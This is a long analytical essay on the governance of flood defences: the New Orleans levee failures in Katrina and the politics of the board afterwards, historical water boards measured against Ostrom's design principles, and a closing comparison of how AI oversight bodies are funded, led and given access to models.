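After the flood of 1953, the Dutch merged their small water boards and put national money into the dikes. Louisiana also merged the boards around New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, which broke through the city's levees, or dikes, on 29 August 2005. The official death toll in New Orleans and southern Louisiana had reached 1,293 by July 2006, according to *Findings and Recommendations* (2006) by the Independent Levee Investigation Team, engineers led from Berkeley. The city's own board, the Orleans Levee District, also ran an airport and two marinas and leased a dock to a casino boat, which made it easy to blame. The board had neglected some of its duties, but a mistake by federal engineers caused the breaches that did most to flood the centre of the city.

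### Who was responsible for the levees

In 1965, after Hurricane Betsy flooded part of the city, Congress made the US Army Corps of Engineers responsible for designing and building the hurricane defences. The plan was to build about 125 miles of levees and floodwalls by 1978 for $85 million. By 2005 the cost had passed $750 million and the system was still incomplete. Local levee districts provided land, paid 30% of the cost and maintained each part once the Corps had finished it. Under federal rules, the districts had to inspect their levees regularly and report to the Corps twice a year, and the Corps had to check their work once a year.

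The Corps' handover of the levees to the Orleans district was confused. *Levees* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2006) found that the Corps was not supposed to transfer any part until the whole ring of protection was complete. It nevertheless sent the district letters handing over individual stretches, and the district never acknowledged them. The Corps also excused the district from the twice-yearly reports and gave it a one-page set of guidelines instead of an operations manual. By an unwritten understanding, the district dealt with "minor" problems and the Corps with "major" ones, and the district had three engineers to judge which were which.

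### Land sales, marinas and a casino boat

The district's side businesses began as a way to pay for levees. In the early twentieth century, the district reclaimed part of Lake Pontchartrain, on the north side of the city, and sold the new land. *Levees Weakened as New Orleans Board, Federal Engineers Feuded*, a Los Angeles Times investigation (Braun and Vartabedian, 2005), traces the parks and beaches to a 1928 state law. The district built its airport on a peninsula of dredged material in the early 1930s.

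The 1965 act left the district with much less flood work but the same property, which state law required it to manage. The governor chose most of the board. Robert Harvey, who became its president in 1992 after giving $5,000 to the governor's campaign, called the post "a plum job" with 300 employees and lots of contracts. He brought in the casino boat and tried unsuccessfully to attract film studios.

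In the year to June 2005, the district collected more than $24 million in property taxes and $14 million from its businesses. These figures are revenues, so they do not show whether the businesses helped pay for the levees or drained money from them. The district also held $21 million in unallocated funds and another $13 million that it could use only for flood protection.

The levee district's emergency centre was at the airport, outside the levees, where a hurricane had already flooded it in 1998. The district studied moving the centre for years, but its chief engineer said that "there was never funding". In 2003 it spent $2.4 million repairing an ornamental fountain, from a fund supported by property taxes. Katrina flooded the centre again, and the staff had to be rescued, mostly by boat, before they could inspect the breaches.

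### What the investigators found

The Senate committee drew on interviews with Corps, state and district officials, the board's minutes and accounts, and a public hearing in December 2005. It found that the yearly joint inspection, a motorcade that stopped at chosen spots, covered at least a hundred miles in about four hours. James Huey, the board's president when Katrina struck, remembered pastries, news cameras and "a nice lunch somewhere".

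The May 2005 inspection skipped the floodwalls on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals, which carry rainwater from the city to the lake, because inspectors could not reach the walls by car. The Corps had probably not inspected those walls since they were completed in the 1990s. In practice, the men who mowed the grass checked for problems. They had no special training, and their only records were timesheets. The chief engineer still expected an "outstanding review" from the Corps.

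*Organized for Failure* (2006), by the Berkeley-led Independent Levee Investigation Team, examines how the whole system developed over forty years. It draws on more than 2,800 documents, over 220 interviews and some 370 contributions from the public. The team concluded that no single organisation was to blame and that nobody had clear responsibility for the system as a whole. It cited a congressional finding that every inspection report from 2001 to 2004 had rated the levees acceptable, although the rules forbade the trees growing along the canals.

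Old design standards and sinking land were also part of the problem. The Corps required the canal levees to withstand only 1.3 times the load it expected. It had developed this margin in the 1950s, mainly for levees protecting thinly populated farmland, and then applied it to a city. The design was also based on a model storm from 1959, and the Corps does not seem to have changed the design when government meteorologists revised that storm in the 1970s. Meanwhile, the land was sinking, and by 2005 some floodwalls stood two or three feet lower than intended.

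Because responsibility was divided, it was unclear who should make emergency repairs once the walls broke. At the Senate hearing, the Corps's local commander said he had thought the levee district was in charge of them. A state official said the districts should respond first, then the state, then the federal government. Huey said the Corps was "unequivocally" in charge.

None of them had a plan for a major breach. State and local crews wanted to fill the gaps with broken concrete, while the Corps wanted to seal off the canal with steel sheets. The commander complained that a man from a neighbouring levee district had used his vehicles to block Corps equipment. Senior officials put the Corps in charge on 1 September. The water in the city levelled off with the lake that same day, so the repairs could do little to prevent further flooding.

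### The case for the board

Three breaches, one on the 17th Street canal and two on the London Avenue canal, let in about 80% to 85% of the water that flooded the main part of the city. The water had not reached the top of the wall at any of the three.

The mistake behind these failures goes back to a 1985 test in which the Corps built a wall of steel sheets in soft soil like that under New Orleans and raised the water against it. The wall leaned, and a gap opened between the steel and the soil on the water side. Water in such a gap also pushes against the buried part of the wall, so the wall can give way long before the water reaches the top. A tarpaulin seems to have hidden the gap from the engineers, according to Rogers, Kemp and colleagues (2015) in *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee*. The engineers concluded that driving the steel beyond a certain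 depth added little strength. The Corps then let designers use a depth of 17 feet instead of 31 to 46 feet, which saved about $100 million.

The Corps had enough information to avoid this mistake. Its instruments had recorded the gap, and the test wall had begun to fail at 8 feet of water instead of the calculated 10. But the Corps had disbanded its permanent panel of outside soil experts in 1978 to save money, and nobody outside the agency reviewed the results.

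Rogers and colleagues also reject the charge that the levee board had blocked a safer design. The Corps had considered two ways to protect the city from storm surges in the canals, putting gates at their mouths or raising the walls along their sides. In 2006 the Berkeley-led team called gates the better solution and blamed quarrels between the levee board and the city's drainage board for preventing them. Braun and Vartabedian described the lobbyist who got Congress to order higher walls in 1990 as part of a stealthy political manoeuvre.

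The board's minutes, which the Berkeley-led team had not seen, tell a less dramatic story:

| Canal | Pumping capacity (cubic feet per second) | Cost of higher walls compared with gates | What the Corps recommended | What happened in Katrina |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17th Street | 9,200 | About the same | Higher walls | One breach, with the water about 5 feet below the top |
| London Avenue | 5,200 | About three times as much | Gates | Two breaches, with the water more than 4 feet below the design level |
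| Orleans Avenue | 2,200 | About five times as much | Gates | No breach, but water came through an unfinished gap |

The Corps itself had recommended walls for the largest canal. It preferred gates on the other two because they were cheaper, and nothing in the project's records suggests that its engineers thought walls were more dangerous. The board had a sensible objection to the gates. They came without new pumps, so once they closed, the city could not pump a hurricane's heavy rain into the lake. The prototype gate had also failed in a model test that board members watched.

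Rogers and Seed, who wrote this rebuttal with two others, had led the Berkeley team, so they were withdrawing their own earlier charge. This makes the paper more persuasive than an ordinary defence of the board. The other two had closer ties to the dispute. Kemp sat on the flood board that replaced the old one, and Bosworth listed an address at levees.org, which campaigns about the levee failures.

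The paper is less convincing when it questions whether gates would have protected the city. Closed gates would have kept the surge away from the canal walls that broke. Rain would have collected behind the gates, but probably much less water than came in from the lake. The choice of walls therefore turned out badly, but it wasn't negligent, because the board had good reason to trust the Corps to build a wall that could withstand the water it was designed for.

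The board also had some part in the engineering. It hired the three firms that designed the raised walls, and Braun and Vartabedian found that all three had given money to politicians with influence over the board. They also report that a Corps engineer warned in 1990 that crews at 17th Street were not driving the steel deep enough. The board had started that work on its own, but by then the Corps had adopted the shallower depth as its standard, and the Corps had the final say over construction.

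### What mission creep still explains

Rogers and colleagues found no evidence that poor maintenance by the district caused the canal breaches. The yearly inspections checked whether the district was cutting the grass and clearing brush, and a surface check could not have revealed that the steel underneath was too short. The famous lunches were therefore a sign of a careless system, but they did not cause the walls to fall.

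Kemp defended the old board over the engineering, but he told The Lens that better inspections might "absolutely" have found signs of trouble (*Post-Katrina reforms make levee, floodwall inspections a daily job*). Residents near the 17th Street breach had reported water in their yards months before the storm. The drainage board later said the water came from a water pipe, and the Senate committee could not establish who was right.

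Mission creep better explains the repairs that the district put off. In 2004 a train wrecked a floodgate on the Industrial Canal, east of the city centre. The railway paid for repairs, and Huey told the board in April 2005 that the gate was an emergency. He had the legal power to skip the usual contracting process, but the gate was still broken when Katrina arrived. When investigators asked why, he said he did not know. The district also knew that a levee in the east of the city was three feet too low. It had paid for such work before and claimed the money back from the Corps, but this time it only wrote to members of Congress.

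The district's inattention is the more likely explanation for the floodgate, since lack of money does not account for it. The Senate committee found that in recent years the board and its committees had spent more time on the businesses than on flood control. Earlier, between 1988 and 1991, when the big decisions about the canals were being made, the board held many special meetings on flood protection alone. Its attention to flood control seems to have declined once the walls were going up and most of the remaining work was upkeep.

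Even so, a board with no marina or other side business could have overlooked a floodgate, because political appointments, a shortage of engineers and confusion over who was responsible would have caused trouble anyway.

### Experts on the board and inspectors on the levees

Louisiana voters approved a constitutional amendment that replaced the local boards with two regional authorities, one for each side of the Mississippi. Ruthie Frierson, who led the citizens' campaign for the reform, says 94% of voters in New Orleans supported it. The Southeast Louisiana Flood Protection Authority-East, which covers most of the city, began work in 2007.

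Under the old system, state legislators nominated candidates and the governor appointed them. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 38:330.1* gives the new authority nine commissioners, whom the governor must appoint from a nominating committee's list. Professional bodies, universities and good-government groups choose the committee's members. The law also reserves places for people with relevant expertise, such as engineers, whereas the Dutch water boards reserve places for particular interests.

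Inspection changed even more. By 2015 the authority had 11 full-time inspectors. Four times a year, three of them walked every foot of 117 miles of levee and 39 miles of floodwall in the Orleans district and checked the water side by boat. Each round took about six weeks. The other eight opened and closed gates and valves every day to make sure they would work in a storm. Inspectors had to fill in standard checklists, and the authority sent a report to the state and the Corps every six months. Inspections took up most of the authority's $24 million yearly budget for operation and maintenance.

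These checks would probably have caught the broken floodgate and the trees, but they would not have caught the short steel, because the inspectors still saw only the surface. Kemp warned that the first sign of an underground problem might be a failure during a storm. In 2015 the authority and the state were working on radar and buried sensors to detect such problems.

### The lawsuit against the oil companies

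In July 2013 the authority sued 97 oil and gas companies, arguing that their canals and pipelines had destroyed coastal wetlands. Wetlands weaken a storm surge before it reaches the levees, and the authority wanted the companies to help pay for the extra protection the city now needed. Governor Bobby Jindal said the authority had overstepped its powers and that the suit would mainly enrich trial lawyers.

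Jindal did not reappoint John Barry, the suit's best-known supporter on the board, when Barry's term ran out. In 2014 the legislature passed a law intended to stop the suit. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2015, finding that the laws the authority relied on gave it no claim against the companies, and an appeals court agreed in 2017.

The suit was relevant to the board's work because wetlands affect the levees. The Berkeley-led team had found that marshes helped one stretch of levee survive Katrina while a similar stretch nearby washed away. Still, opponents could reasonably see it as mission creep for a levee board to sue the state's largest industry. The episode also showed that the reform's nominating committee, which could keep unqualified people off the board, could not protect a qualified member who had angered the governor.

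### Governor Landry's changes

Jeff Landry, who took office in 2024, was the next governor to clash with the system. That May he refused to put forward Norma Jean Mattei, a civil engineer whom the nominating committee had chosen unanimously. The committee's chair said this "negates the function" of independent vetting, according to *Levee authority in turmoil*, a timeline by a local reporter. In June Landry signed a law that let him pick the board's president, whom the commissioners had previously elected.

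The governor chose Roy Carubba, a civil engineer who had just joined the board. Shane Guidry, a businessman who held no official post but was a friend of the governor, had recommended Carubba, who said he reported to Guidry. The regional director, who ran the agency day to day, resigned after a conflict with Carubba and Guidry over the levee police.

Four commissioners resigned in the spring of 2025. Three of them wrote to Guidry that morale, readiness and the focus on flood protection had suffered under Carubba. One, Roy Arrigo, said department heads had orders not to answer his questions. That left the board with five members, and it needed all five for a quorum. When Carubba missed the May meeting, the board could not approve its emergency plan before hurricane season began. It approved the plan in June.

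WWNO's *20 years after Katrina, politics creeping back into flood protection, raising concerns* reports that more than 25 staff also left under Carubba, from a workforce of just over 200, including four of the five people the agency considered essential in a storm.

Landry's allies also tried to change how commissioners were chosen. *Gov. Jeff Landry’s controversial bid to overhaul New Orleans flood agency* (Lubben, 2025) describes a bill that would have removed the nominating committee's role for the east bank and required one commissioner to have experience in law enforcement. The version the legislature passed unanimously in June kept the committee but required it to offer two names instead of one for an unexpected vacancy. It also let commissioners serve three consecutive terms instead of two.

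### The governor's case

Guidry mainly argued that the committee could decide who joined the board by sending the governor a single name. He called its members "kingmakers" whom nobody could remove, and said a governor should be able to choose between qualified people. His point is fair because voters can remove a governor but not a nominating committee. But his argument supports the law that passed better than it supports the original bill, which would have let the governor choose without the committee. Guidry also said he wanted the agency to concentrate on floods, and that he owned an expensive house 150 feet from the 17th Street canal.

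Carubba said that the governor had sent him to make sure nobody flooded, to restore the police department and to stop "self-dealing". He cited a 2022 state audit in which around 30% of responding staff said they had experienced or witnessed discrimination in the past year. The authority said it had since carried out the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general opened an investigation in 2024, but Mark Davis, a water law expert at Tulane University, said in 2025 that Carubba had not produced evidence for the more serious charges.

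In July 2025, Governor Landry thanked Carubba for his leadership and replaced him as president with Peter Vicari, who owned a vintage car auction and had attended one board meeting. The nominating committee had put forward both Vicari and the head of civil engineering at the University of New Orleans, and Landry had appointed Vicari to the board. Landry also appointed Kerwyn King, an engineer the committee had not recommended. King resigned after legislators questioned whether his appointment was legal, but the state's list of commissioners shows him back on the board from October.

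The critics have shown that the agency lost experience and that politics again influences who runs it, but not that the levees are weaker. The new team has not faced a storm like Katrina. Jeff Williams, whom Carubba hired in 2025 and who soon became interim regional director, argued that the remaining career staff were the people actually doing the work.

### Levee police in 2026

The police force has become the clearest new risk of mission creep. By July 2025 its chief, Joshua Rondeno, was earning $208,000 a year, the highest salary at the agency and nearly twice his predecessor's (Lubben 2025, *Top cop at New Orleans’ flood protection agency granted promotion*). In March 2026 the board approved a large increase in police spending for the second year in a row. It had added 19 police positions while a third of the engineering department's positions were vacant (Lubben 2026, *New Orleans levee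 police to see another spending boost in new budget*).

The agency says that public safety requires a stronger police force. Police can also stop people from damaging a levee, and the engineering posts may be empty for reasons unrelated to police spending. But the agency was expanding a side task while its main one was short of staff. John Barry had warned in 2025 that a future board might have to choose between a maintenance job and new police cars.

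At a state Senate hearing in May 2026, Vicari acknowledged that the board had let Rondeno draft his own employment contract (Lubben, 2026). Legislators were already looking for ways to regain some control. Representative Stephanie Hilferty's *HB No. 1240* (Louisiana Legislature, 2026) would require the Senate to vote again on every commissioner in office on 1 December 2026. The House put the bill back on the calendar in April, but it had not passed by early June.

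Some of the gaps have closed. Williams is now listed as regional director, and the nominating committee was still meeting in April. But all seven commissioners on the state's list in May had started their terms in October 2024 or later, so nobody on the board had served before Landry took office. By 16 July, during the hurricane season, the minutes of the Southeast Louisiana Flood Protection Authority-East (2026) listed only six commissioners for its nine seats, and Carubba was not among them.

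## What explains survival and failure in the water cases

The reformed New Orleans levee authority was in political trouble within twenty years, while other water institutions run by landlords or nobles lasted for centuries. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Who paid | Who decided | Who inspected | How rules changed | Main failure | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
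| Coastal Flanders, 1280–1570 | Landowners | Owners' assembly, later the largest owners | Dike aldermen | By assembly vote; sharing costs more widely took a flood and the Habsburg government | Owners held spending down | The boards survived, but the sea took 45 parishes |
| Guelders and Groningen, 1400–1800 | Landowners and tenants | Large owners in Guelders; farmers, then gentry, in Groningen | Local water officials | Rarely, because custom was strong | Dike duties fell on people who could not afford them | Severe floods, then recovery in Groningen |
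| English commissions, 1427–1930 | Landowners who benefited | Crown commissioners; in the Fens, a corporation of large owners | Local juries | By act of Parliament or court ruling | Costs rose as peat sank, but two-thirds of the land paid no general tax | The Fens corporation broke up; small boards lasted |
| Venice, 1501–2014 | The state | Nobles, later a ministry in Rome | The water magistracy | By state decree or special law | Officials served the builder they supervised | The government abolished the office; the barriers work |
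| Dutch boards since 1953 | Residents, landowners and businesses | Mostly elected boards | The boards, under outside supervision | By national law and mergers | Small boards could not afford higher dikes | 2,670 boards became 21; no comparable flood since |
| Dutch flood standards and fund | The state and the boards | Cabinet and parliament | Dike managers, then a national inspectorate | By decree, with a review every twelve years | Money and work lag behind the standard | 230 of 1,400 km finished by January 2026 |
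| New Orleans | Local taxpayers and the federal government | A board of political appointees; federal engineers | The board and the engineers | By act of Congress or state law | A design error, and a distracted board | The city flooded; the state merged the boards |

All seven cases had money or labour to draw on and someone whose job was to inspect, so those features alone can't explain why some places stayed dry and others flooded.

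### Valencia's water court

In *Governing the commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) asked how groups of farmers, herders and fishers had shared a resource for centuries without using it up. Many economists had assumed that only private owners or the state could prevent overuse.

Part of her evidence came from the farmland around Valencia in eastern Spain, where eight main canals share the river Turia. Farmers on seven of them elect their own canal's head, the syndic, who must farm land there himself. For centuries the syndics have met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral as a water court. They use no lawyers, and many other farmers watch. The syndic of the canal in dispute stands aside while the others question the people involved and decide at once, following that canal's own rules.

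When the river is low, farmers take water in a fixed order. Each may use as much as his crops need, but a farmer who is not at his gate when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. The next farmer in line is therefore usually close by, watching the one ahead of him. Ostrom points out that watching takes almost no extra effort, because he has to be there anyway.

Surviving books of fines from Castellón, which had a similar system, suggest that the system worked well. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, most of them for a few pennies or less. About 1,000 farmers each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and the books record about 200 thefts, or one for every 125 chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the farmers passed up about 97% of their chances to steal.

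### Eight principles and 77 cases

Ostrom compared the Spanish canals with long-lived systems in Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines. She found seven principles common to all of them, and an eighth in the larger, more complex systems. She called the list speculative and did not claim that any of the principles was necessary.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the list against 91 later studies. It took 77 cases, including failures, from the more detailed studies and split three of the principles in two. In the table, a case supports a principle if the group followed it and succeeded, or did not follow it and failed. The last column applies each principle to dikes.

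| Principle | Cases for | Cases against | Example from water boards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 | Everyone knows which farms owe upkeep |
| 1b. The resource has clear limits | 29 | 13 | The board knows which land the dike protects |
| 2a. Rules fit local conditions | 25 | 5 | The tax allows for sinking peat |
| 2b. What people put in matches what they get out | 20 | 2 | Inland farms help pay for the sea dike |
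| 3. Most people affected can help change the rules | 36 | 13 | Tenants vote as well as owners |
| 4a. Someone monitors | 50 | 13 | Inspectors walk the dike |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 | Inspectors answer to the people behind the dike |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow | 25 | 11 | An inn bill comes before the loss of land |
| 6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 | Local judges rule on a neglected stretch |
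| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 | The count stays out of Rijnland's water works |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers | 34 | 17 | Local boards work under one river authority |

The best-supported principles are accountable monitors (4b) and a fair match between costs and benefits (2b). Of the 28 groups whose monitors were users or answered to them, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten groups without such monitors. Having several layers made less difference, as 27 of the 40 groups with them succeeded, compared with four of the 11 without.

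These counts may overstate support for the principles, because a researcher who knows that a group failed may look harder for something it lacked. However, the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more than the 60 that tested them openly. It can also be hard to tell cause from effect. Cox and colleagues cite work by Agrawal and Chhatre on 95 community forests in India, where forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards after a forest had already deteriorated, much as Flemish boards raised their taxes after a storm. The review also has no category for flood protection, and 68 of its 91 studies cover forests, irrigation or fisheries.

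Historians of Spain have questioned the Valencian evidence itself. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) compared the accounts that Ostrom relied on with research published since the 1980s. He agrees that irrigators had considerable local autonomy, but doubts that their communities were always democratic, made up of peasants or as stable as she thought. According to *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este* (2011), most Spanish specialists reject the claim that irrigators could change the rules themselves, and some of the eight principles were at times missing. Principle 3 may therefore have been weak in one of the places that inspired it.

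Northern Groningen fits the principles best of the water cases. Floods did little damage while the farmers who maintained the dikes mostly owned their land and took turns in the water offices. The flood disasters of 1686 and 1717 came as tenants were taking over the maintenance and the gentry were taking over the offices.

The Venetian Republic's water magistracy fits the explanation worst. Nobles ran it, and the mainland villages it exposed to floods had no vote, yet it lasted almost three centuries. The later Italian office of the same name is a better example of principle 4b, because its officials were supposed to supervise the builder for the public but ended up serving the builder.

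### Why dikes are harder to maintain than canals

If a canal leaks or a neighbour steals water, the farmer at the far end has a dry field within days, but a weak dike can look sound until a storm. About 25 times a year, a Castellón farmer found out whether the canal was working and his neighbours were doing their part. A dike with a 2% chance of a severe surge each year would take 1,250 years, on average, to be tested 25 times. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom lists good information about the results of past actions among the conditions that affect whether people cooperate.

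Her Philippine case shows how much people will do when they can see the damage. Nine irrigation groups shared a dam made of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. In some years the river destroyed it three or four times, and members didn't need an inspector to convince them that it needed work. In 1980 the average working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour and missed only about two of them, although the work was hard and sometimes dangerous.

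Stealing irrigation water also has an obvious victim, because the next farmer gets less, but a farmer who neglects his stretch of dike takes nothing from his neighbours that day. Irrigators can refuse water to someone who won't pay. A dike protects everyone behind it, so dike boards needed other penalties, such as fines or taking the land. But Rijnland could threaten to cut off Hogeveen's drainage, because a board can withhold drainage from a single village.

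Regular inspection gives dike owners some of the feedback that irrigators get from their fields, but only if the inspectors can see the part that may fail. In New Orleans, inspectors checked the grass, but the fatal weakness was in the steel underground.

### A single task and a separate tax

A board with one task and its own tax doesn't have to compete with schools or hospitals for money every year. The Dutch boards since 1953 fit this explanation best. Even sewage treatment, their large second task, had its own charge. The national Delta Fund is less secure, because most of its income depends on a yearly vote in parliament.

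Defenders of the boards say that a separate body forces politicians to weigh water against other interests openly. Mostert reports the reply that firefighting, education and health care are just as important and have no such boards. A partial answer is that parents will probably notice a failing school long before residents notice a weak dike. Mostert also notes that the provinces could manage water with a tax reserved for it, although water management would then be less independent. So the benefit may come more from the tax than from the separate board, and the Dutch case cannot separate the two effects.

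Even the Dutch boards needed outside money. In 1963 the government offered to pay 75% of the cost of strengthening their sea dikes, while the boards and parliament wanted it to pay 95%. By the end of the decade, the government had agreed to pay the full cost. It also began subsidising the upkeep of river dikes in 1969 and of coastal dikes in 1971.

Coastal Flanders fits this explanation worst. Its boards had their own land tax, but the people who paid the tax also set it, and the large owners chose to cut spending. At Gaternisse they blocked emergency repairs. A separate tax prevents a government from spending the money on something else, but it does not make the payers raise enough. In New Orleans, by contrast, the old levee district had money to spare while an important floodgate stood broken.

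### Rules that match wealth and power

Van Bavel and colleagues argue that dike rules fail when they don't keep up with changes in the distribution of wealth. In five of their ten historical periods, the rules had fallen behind changes in who owned or farmed the land, and three of those five had severe floods. In the other five, the rules suited the society or people were adapting them, and only one had severe floods. This supports the argument, but with so few periods, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. The count also depends on including Flanders after 1425 among the periods when the rules had fallen behind, although the boards there adapted a little.

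The argument is also hard to disprove. In Guelders, severe floods followed a reform, and the study attributes them to the transition. In Flanders, the worst floods came when land use was becoming more equal. On a hospital estate at Zuienkerke, near Bruges, the Gini coefficient for leased land fell from 0.63 in 1310 to 0.55 in 1369. The study also counts the Flemish case as a mismatch, because a cash tax no longer suited small farmers. If rising inequality, falling inequality and reform can each explain a flood, very few floods could count against the theory.

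Groningen again fits best, because the labour duty stayed the same while the land behind the dikes changed owners. Ostrom's list describes a lasting arrangement at one moment, whereas van Bavel and colleagues show how such an arrangement can stop working over time. Ostrom could not have seen this in her own long-lived cases, because none of those groups had large differences in wealth.

New Orleans fits worst, because the most damaging breaches there came from a misread engineering test, which changes in who owned property do not help to explain.

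### What people learned from disasters

The Dutch response to the flood of 1953 is the best example of learning from a disaster, though the flood was not the only cause of reform. According to Mostert, South Holland was already setting up boards to manage the flood defences of whole islands, and the disaster sped this up. Zeeland is better evidence that the flood itself contributed to reform, because less had changed there before the flood and it got boards for whole islands between 1953 and 1965.

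Groningen fits worst, because it kept its old labour duty after the flood of 1686. Van Bavel and colleagues conclude that rules tended to change only when floods directly hurt the rich and powerful. That would explain why the deaths of poor labourers had so little effect, but not why the Guelders landlords left the rules unchanged after losing rent in the flood of 1551.

People can also learn the wrong lesson, or only part of the right one. After the flood of 1966, Italy eventually built barriers that work for Venice, but it also put a single builder in charge of the lagoon works, which made corruption more likely.

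### Survivorship bias

Ostrom chose her cases because they had endured, which makes it hard to know whether her principles explain their survival. If 100 water boards were equally well run, and each had a 1% chance every year of a flood that destroyed it for good, about 13 would still exist after 200 years. A historian who studied only those 13 might find that they all held open meetings or fined people gently, and conclude that this had saved them, even though the other 87 could have done the same.

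The review by Cox and colleagues partly corrects for this by including failures. For example, 30 of the 63 cases it used to examine who may use the resource had failed. The history of dikes has no comparable sample. Drowned parishes usually left much less behind than boards that lasted, which could keep their archives. Van Bavel and colleagues also had to choose regions with good records.

A water board's survival is a poor measure of the protection it provides. The Bedford Level Corporation in the Fens lasted 257 years, but landowners spent much of that time setting up other bodies to do its work. Venice's magistracy protected the lagoon partly by sending floodwater to the mainland. Most of the Dutch boards that existed in 1953 have disappeared, and people are safer because larger boards took over the dikes.

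### Ranking the explanations

Measurements taken over time are the firmest evidence, but they mostly show how conditions changed. Tax accounts show that fewer people owned the land in Flanders, an iron post shows how far the peat sank at Holme Fen, and dike assessments show the size of the Dutch backlog, but none of these proves why a particular dike broke.

Investigations give better evidence about causes. Engineers established how the New Orleans walls failed, a Senate committee documented the careless inspections, and an Italian court described how officials came to serve the builder. Investigators can still be wrong, as when the Berkeley-led team first blamed the levee board for rejecting a safer design. The claims that landlords' thrift or outdated rules caused floods, and that insiders helped the Dutch boards survive, rest mainly on historians' judgement.

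Ostrom's principles rank first, mainly because 2b and 4b did best in the review and explain much of what went wrong in the water cases. Costs did not match benefits (2b) in Groningen, in Zeeland before 1953 or in the Fens, where owners of higher ground paid nothing towards the drains that carried away their water. Inspectors depended on the wrong people (4b) at Moerkerke in Flanders and in modern Venice. Principle 7, on leaving users to make their own rules, does much worse. Local boards in Flanders and the Netherlands often refused to share costs until a higher authority stepped in.

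Whether rules keep up with changes in wealth and power comes second. This explains how a fair division of costs can become unfair, but the evidence comes from only three regions. A separate tax comes third because it protects money already set aside for upkeep but offers no protection against payers who want a lower bill. Disasters come last. A flood can weaken the opponents of reform, as it did in the Netherlands, but in Groningen the city and the countryside were both strong enough to keep refusing to pay.

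## AI oversight bodies today: mandate, money and access

Inspectors in the water cases did badly when they depended on the people whose work they checked, as at Moerkerke and in modern Venice. Today's AI oversight bodies are too young to judge by how long they last, but we can already see who pays them, who picks their leaders and who lets them examine the models.

Three of the four bodies compared here belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, known until autumn 2026 as CAISI) test advanced models. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The fourth, METR, is an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and investigates how they misbehave.

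| Body | Legal basis | Who could close it | Money | Who picks its head | Access to models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government decision | Ministers | About $80 million a year from the state | The science and technology department | By agreement |
| CAISSI | A Commerce Department decision | The Commerce Secretary | $10–11 million a year from Congress | The Commerce Department | By agreement |
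| EU AI Office | A European Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | The Commission could reorganise it, but only EU lawmakers could remove the duties | The EU budget | The Commission | A legal right |
| METR | An independent nonprofit | Its board, or donors who stopped giving | Donations | Its board | By agreement |

### New names and new missions

The UK institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, focused it more on national security and crime, and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The institute continued to test frontier models.

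The American body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration launched it as the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the center changed its name again.

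The American center's mission changed along with its name. In a March 2026 presentation, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2026)), listed five focus areas for the center. The first three were to spread AI through the American economy, to help American AI find users abroad and to track competition with China. The other two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing models for dangers to the public could fit under secure deployment, and the center still does such tests. But it now has to promote the products it tests, which gives it a reason to be less strict with them.

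The EU AI Office has kept its name since the Commission created it in January 2024. METR started as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent under its current name in December 2023.

### Who pays

Unlike a Dutch water board, none of the four bodies levies its own tax. In an April letter asking for more money, a group of House members (2026) wrote that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion the year before. That included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. CAISI's share was about half a percent of the budget of NIST, its parent agency.

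Other figures are slightly higher. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts the center's current funding at $11 million, while IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on it, gives an operating budget of $15 million. IFP estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year for its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. Its British counterpart already gets about $80 million a year, based on ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that puts $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

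The administration has asked Congress to raise the center's funding to $28 million in 2027, a large increase but still only a third of IFP's estimate. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. The stated reasons for the center's increase are faster innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A later administration that cared less about those aims could easily cut the money again.

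OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that developers don't always want a weak supervisor. A developer may also prefer one federal tester to a different set of rules in every state.

METR relies on donations. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free model access and computing credits. It still needs a developer's permission for access to its models.

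### Who decides at the American center

The Commerce Department hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, TechNews reported in July (*美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數*, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

The White House has moved closer to running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked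 staff to report to it informally.

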